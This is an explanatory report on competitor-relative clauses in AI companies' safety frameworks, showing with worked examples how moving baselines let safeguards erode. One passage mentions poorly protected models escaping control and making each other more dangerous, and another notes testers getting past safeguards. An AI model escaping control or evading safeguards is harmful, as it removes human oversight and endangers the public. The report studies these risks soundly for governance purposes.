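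In the worked example, attackers make 40 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success causes $50 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If rivals' tools raise the success rate to 6%, expected harm rises to $120 million. If a developer then finishes a model that helps attackers exactly as much as those tools do, the model adds no expected harm, as long as every attacker already uses the rivals' tools. Before the rivals' release, the same model would have added $20 million a year.

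A relative standard limits a model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what would happen without it, while an absolute standard limits the total harm. Suppose the relative limit is $25 million and the absolute limit is $125 million. Before the rivals' release, both allow a success rate of up to 6.25%. The release raises the success rate without the model from 5% to 6%, so the relative limit then allows up to 7.25%. The absolute limit still allows only 6.25%, which reduces the harm the model may add from $25 million to $5 million.

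### What the companies' clauses allow

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the 13 safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models, though some did so only implicitly.

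Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It also had to consult governments. Under a less strict footnote in version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

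The footnote was an exception to Anthropic's public commitment, described in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3, in February 2026. The latest version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

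Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when some of these competitors can make the argument and others can't.

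In version 3, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing a dangerous model, but it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* was therefore too definite in saying that Anthropic would not stop if a competitor had already released a comparable model.

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish an explanation if it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. The explanation must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, any benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must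 approve the decision.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must acknowledge the change publicly. It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

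The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If a rival's safeguards stopped 40% of attempted misuse, OpenAI could let its own rate fall from 90% to 45% and still comply. Most of the protection therefore comes from the test of whether overall risk would "meaningfully" increase, which OpenAI applies itself, with no stated numerical threshold. The clause may also change. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but the company began rewriting the framework in August.

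Meta's first framework, in 2025, had a broader version of the idea. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning the attack would not happen without that particular model. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would avoid the threshold if another model could enable the same attack. If the definition is read literally, two equally dangerous models would each avoid the threshold because the other exists.

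In version 2, Meta asks instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack. More than one model can do that, so a rival's release no longer automatically puts Meta's model below the threshold. Meta may still re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve", which could make them stronger or weaker.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept an option to lower its recommended security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Stelling and colleagues marked the company down for letting marginal risk relative to competitors justify a release.

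Microsoft measures how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Both clauses can lower safeguards, though neither mentions doing so, because each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, a new model has to be more capable to count as dangerous.

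### Has any company used its clause?

No company appears to have announced that it relaxed its safeguards because of a competitor. In its July text, Anthropic describes a world in which careless developers set the pace, and adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, instead reports that the company paused training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

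Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI and reviewed by an editor, relays a Financial Times story that Anthropic has activated part of its safety policy. The article mentions critics who accuse Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic relied on a competitor's weaker safeguards.

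The lack of announcements is weaker evidence about the other four companies, because they don't promise public notice in the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote. A comparison with competitors can also matter before a company decides on safeguards. If Microsoft concluded that a model added little to what people could already download, the model might never reach a threshold, and Microsoft would have no safeguard to relax.

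### Marginal risk relative to what?

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025, apparently listed by a machine-learning conference as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*) distinguishes two baselines for reporting marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that companies' frameworks are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

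Williams and colleagues list other options, including the developer's own previous model and human performance on the same task. The table uses invented success rates to show how the choice can change the verdict on a single model. In this example, attackers who use the model succeed 6.5% of the time, and the limit on added harm is $25 million a year.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Harm added per year | Verdict |
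|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 5% | $30 million | Over the limit |
| The developer's previous model | 5.5% | $20 million | Within the limit |
| The best competing model | 6% | $10 million | Within the limit |

All three comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The first estimates how much more dangerous attackers are with AI than without it. The last estimates how much would change if the developer cancelled the release. If a developer reports only "a small increase in risk", readers can't tell which comparison it used.

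A company can use more than one baseline. Anthropic's current policy defines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons partly by what a team could do with the best models of 2023. But when Anthropic decides whether to proceed with a dangerous model, it can compare itself with today's competitors. Its standard for proceeding can therefore change as competitors do, even though the threshold stays fixed.

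### How acceptable steps add up

The main danger of a post-AI baseline is that it rises with every release. If five models come out one after another, whether from one company or five, and each adds one percentage point to attackers' success rate, the baseline rises by five points.

| Release | Success rate | Harm added since the last release | Harm added since the start | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
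| First | 6% | $20 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| Second | 7% | $20 million | $40 million | $140 million |
| Third | 8% | $20 million | $60 million | $160 million |
| Fourth | 9% | $20 million | $80 million | $180 million |
| Fifth | 10% | $20 million | $100 million | $200 million |

Every release is within the $25 million limit, but total harm doubles. Each release raises the baseline for the next one, and nothing in the rule lowers it again. This can happen even if every developer is honest and makes no mistakes. Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, in which each model appears safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has called it "risk creep".

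Harm can grow faster if the limit is a percentage of existing harm. If existing harm is $100 million and each release may increase it by 20%, the first can add $20 million and the fifth about $41 million, bringing the total to about $249 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk, and is especially critical of judging each open-weight release against the last.

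### The case for relative standards

A developer controls only its own models. If attackers can already succeed 6% of the time with rivals' tools, expected harm is $120 million a year whether the developer blocks all misuse of an equally capable model or none of it. An absolute standard may require the developer to pay for safeguards that prevent no attacks.

Those safeguards can also do harm that a developer would miss if it considered only misuse. A hospital's security staff may need a model to find the same weaknesses that an attacker would look for. If defenders with full access could cut the attackers' success rate from 6% to 5.5%, refusing their requests would cost $10 million a year in attacks they could have prevented.

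*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports using marginal risk, the risk a model adds, for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. Otherwise, a developer would be responsible for harm it had nothing to do with. Marginal risk is also usually easier to estimate, because comparing two groups of people is easier than estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe. For open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a release adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools.

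Anthropic's argument for version 3 is that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and perhaps its influence on policy. This argument could be right even if the developer's safeguards work well, because it concerns later years.

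An unconditional promise can also make a company less honest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. A company may be more willing to admit that a model is dangerous if it doesn't then have to stop.

Other industries also use relative standards. Williams and colleagues cite a European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That principle uses good existing systems to set a minimum, whereas the AI clauses let a company weaken its safeguards towards those of a less safe competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

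### Why a rival's weak safeguards may not be a good excuse

The claim that a model matching its rivals adds no harm depends on attackers already using the rivals' models, which they may not know about or may find hard to run. Suppose only half of the 40 attacks involve those models. Those 20 attacks succeed 6% of the time and the other 20 succeed 5% of the time, so expected harm is $110 million. If the developer then removes the safeguards from a well-known, easy-to-use model that is just as capable as the rivals', and all the attackers use it, all 40 attacks succeed 6% of the time and expected harm rises by $10 million to $120 million.

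Attackers can also use two models together, for example one that is better at finding weaknesses and another that is better at writing convincing emails. If the combination raised the success rate to 7%, which neither model could achieve alone, total harm would be $140 million.

The argument is weaker still for harm that doesn't come from attackers. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many use it, and a rival's equally bad chatbot doesn't protect them. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about losing control of AI. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second such model roughly doubles that chance, and the two could make each other more dangerous if both escaped.

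Even for misuse, a developer needs to establish that the other model has passed the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. The first is hard to establish even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it still hadn't determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A competitor's published test results may be exaggerated or measured differently, and outsiders may be unable to see some of its safeguards, such as monitoring for suspicious accounts.

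A company that would save money by concluding that its rival is careless is a poor judge of whether that is true. It knows its own safeguards in detail but learns about its rival's mostly when they fail, so it may overestimate the difference without meaning to mislead.

The influence argument has a similar weakness, because any developer can make it. If five companies each believe they are the most responsible, each can conclude that the world needs it at the frontier, and all five will continue. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that counting competitors' expected models in the baseline could make every company reckless, partly because each expects the others to be reckless.

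The clauses could also weaken safeguards across the industry. One careless release could lead several companies to lower their protections at about the same time, which Williams and colleagues call a "race to the bottom". Or protections could decline slowly, as each company makes a change too small to attract attention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns that total risk could rise undetected when developers compare their models with a shifting baseline.

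Careful developers need to trust that others will stay careful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Anthropic's openness about changing its policy, but argued that breaking promises people had relied on made it harder for companies and governments to coordinate in future. Keeping a conditional promise might damage trust less than withdrawing an unconditional one, but competitors can't rely on a conditional promise unless they can tell when its conditions apply.

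A court might also reject the excuse that other developers were already less safe. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill without its asbestos, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. A developer that introduced a safeguard and later removed it would also struggle to claim that the risk was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, so their example shows only that liability is possible.

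### Can the clauses be made safer?

One proposal is to keep the baseline fixed. If developers measured all five releases against the original 5% success rate, the second would add $40 million and fail the $25 million test. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. But this comparison gets harder over time, because volunteers who have used AI for years can't forget what they learned from it, and companies withdraw old models. Developers should therefore save the results of today's comparison groups.

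A fixed baseline can also miss combined effects. Five companies could each release a model that, used alone, raises an attacker's success rate from 5% to 6%. Each model would pass, even if an attacker who used all five would succeed 10% of the time.

A cap on total harm would prevent this, but one company can't enforce it. With a cap of $125 million, the first release in the table would leave $5 million for everyone else. Someone would have to decide who could use the remainder, or who had to strengthen safeguards to make room. A regulator could do that for the companies in its jurisdiction, but not for a foreign developer of open-weight models. Total harm is also very uncertain, as the forecasters' disagreement about epidemics showed.

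Even an unenforceable cap is useful because, if the estimated total approaches it, governments and companies have a reason to act together before the risk becomes unacceptable, as Alaga and Chen recommend. They also want developers to state which baseline they use and to be more open about the factors that affect risk. In the example at the start of this section, a developer could report that its model adds no expected harm beyond that from rivals' tools, that it adds $20 million compared with a world without AI, and that total expected harm is $120 million. Similarly, Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its marginal contribution is limited.

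Giving public notice of relaxed safeguards takes little effort and lets outsiders challenge a bad comparison with other developers. Notice works best before the change, while critics can still affect the decision. It can't stop a company determined to relax its safeguards, and it might encourage others to do the same. Secrecy would still be worse, because competitors would have to guess what the company had changed.

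Outside confirmation would address self-serving judgements more directly. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute could check whether a rival's model is as capable as claimed and how easily testers get past its safeguards. This is simplest for open-weight models, which anyone can test. The argument for relaxing safeguards also lasts longest for these models because nobody can recall them, whereas a rival with a closed model could fix its safeguards the following week. Confirming that attackers would switch to the rival's model is harder and would require evidence about what they use.

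The developer also needs to repeat the comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a test at release doesn't establish how much harm a model may cause later, for example after fine-tuning. It proposes defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. For a closed model, a developer could have any relaxation expire after three months unless an outside tester confirmed again that attackers had an equally capable alternative and that total harm was still below the cap.
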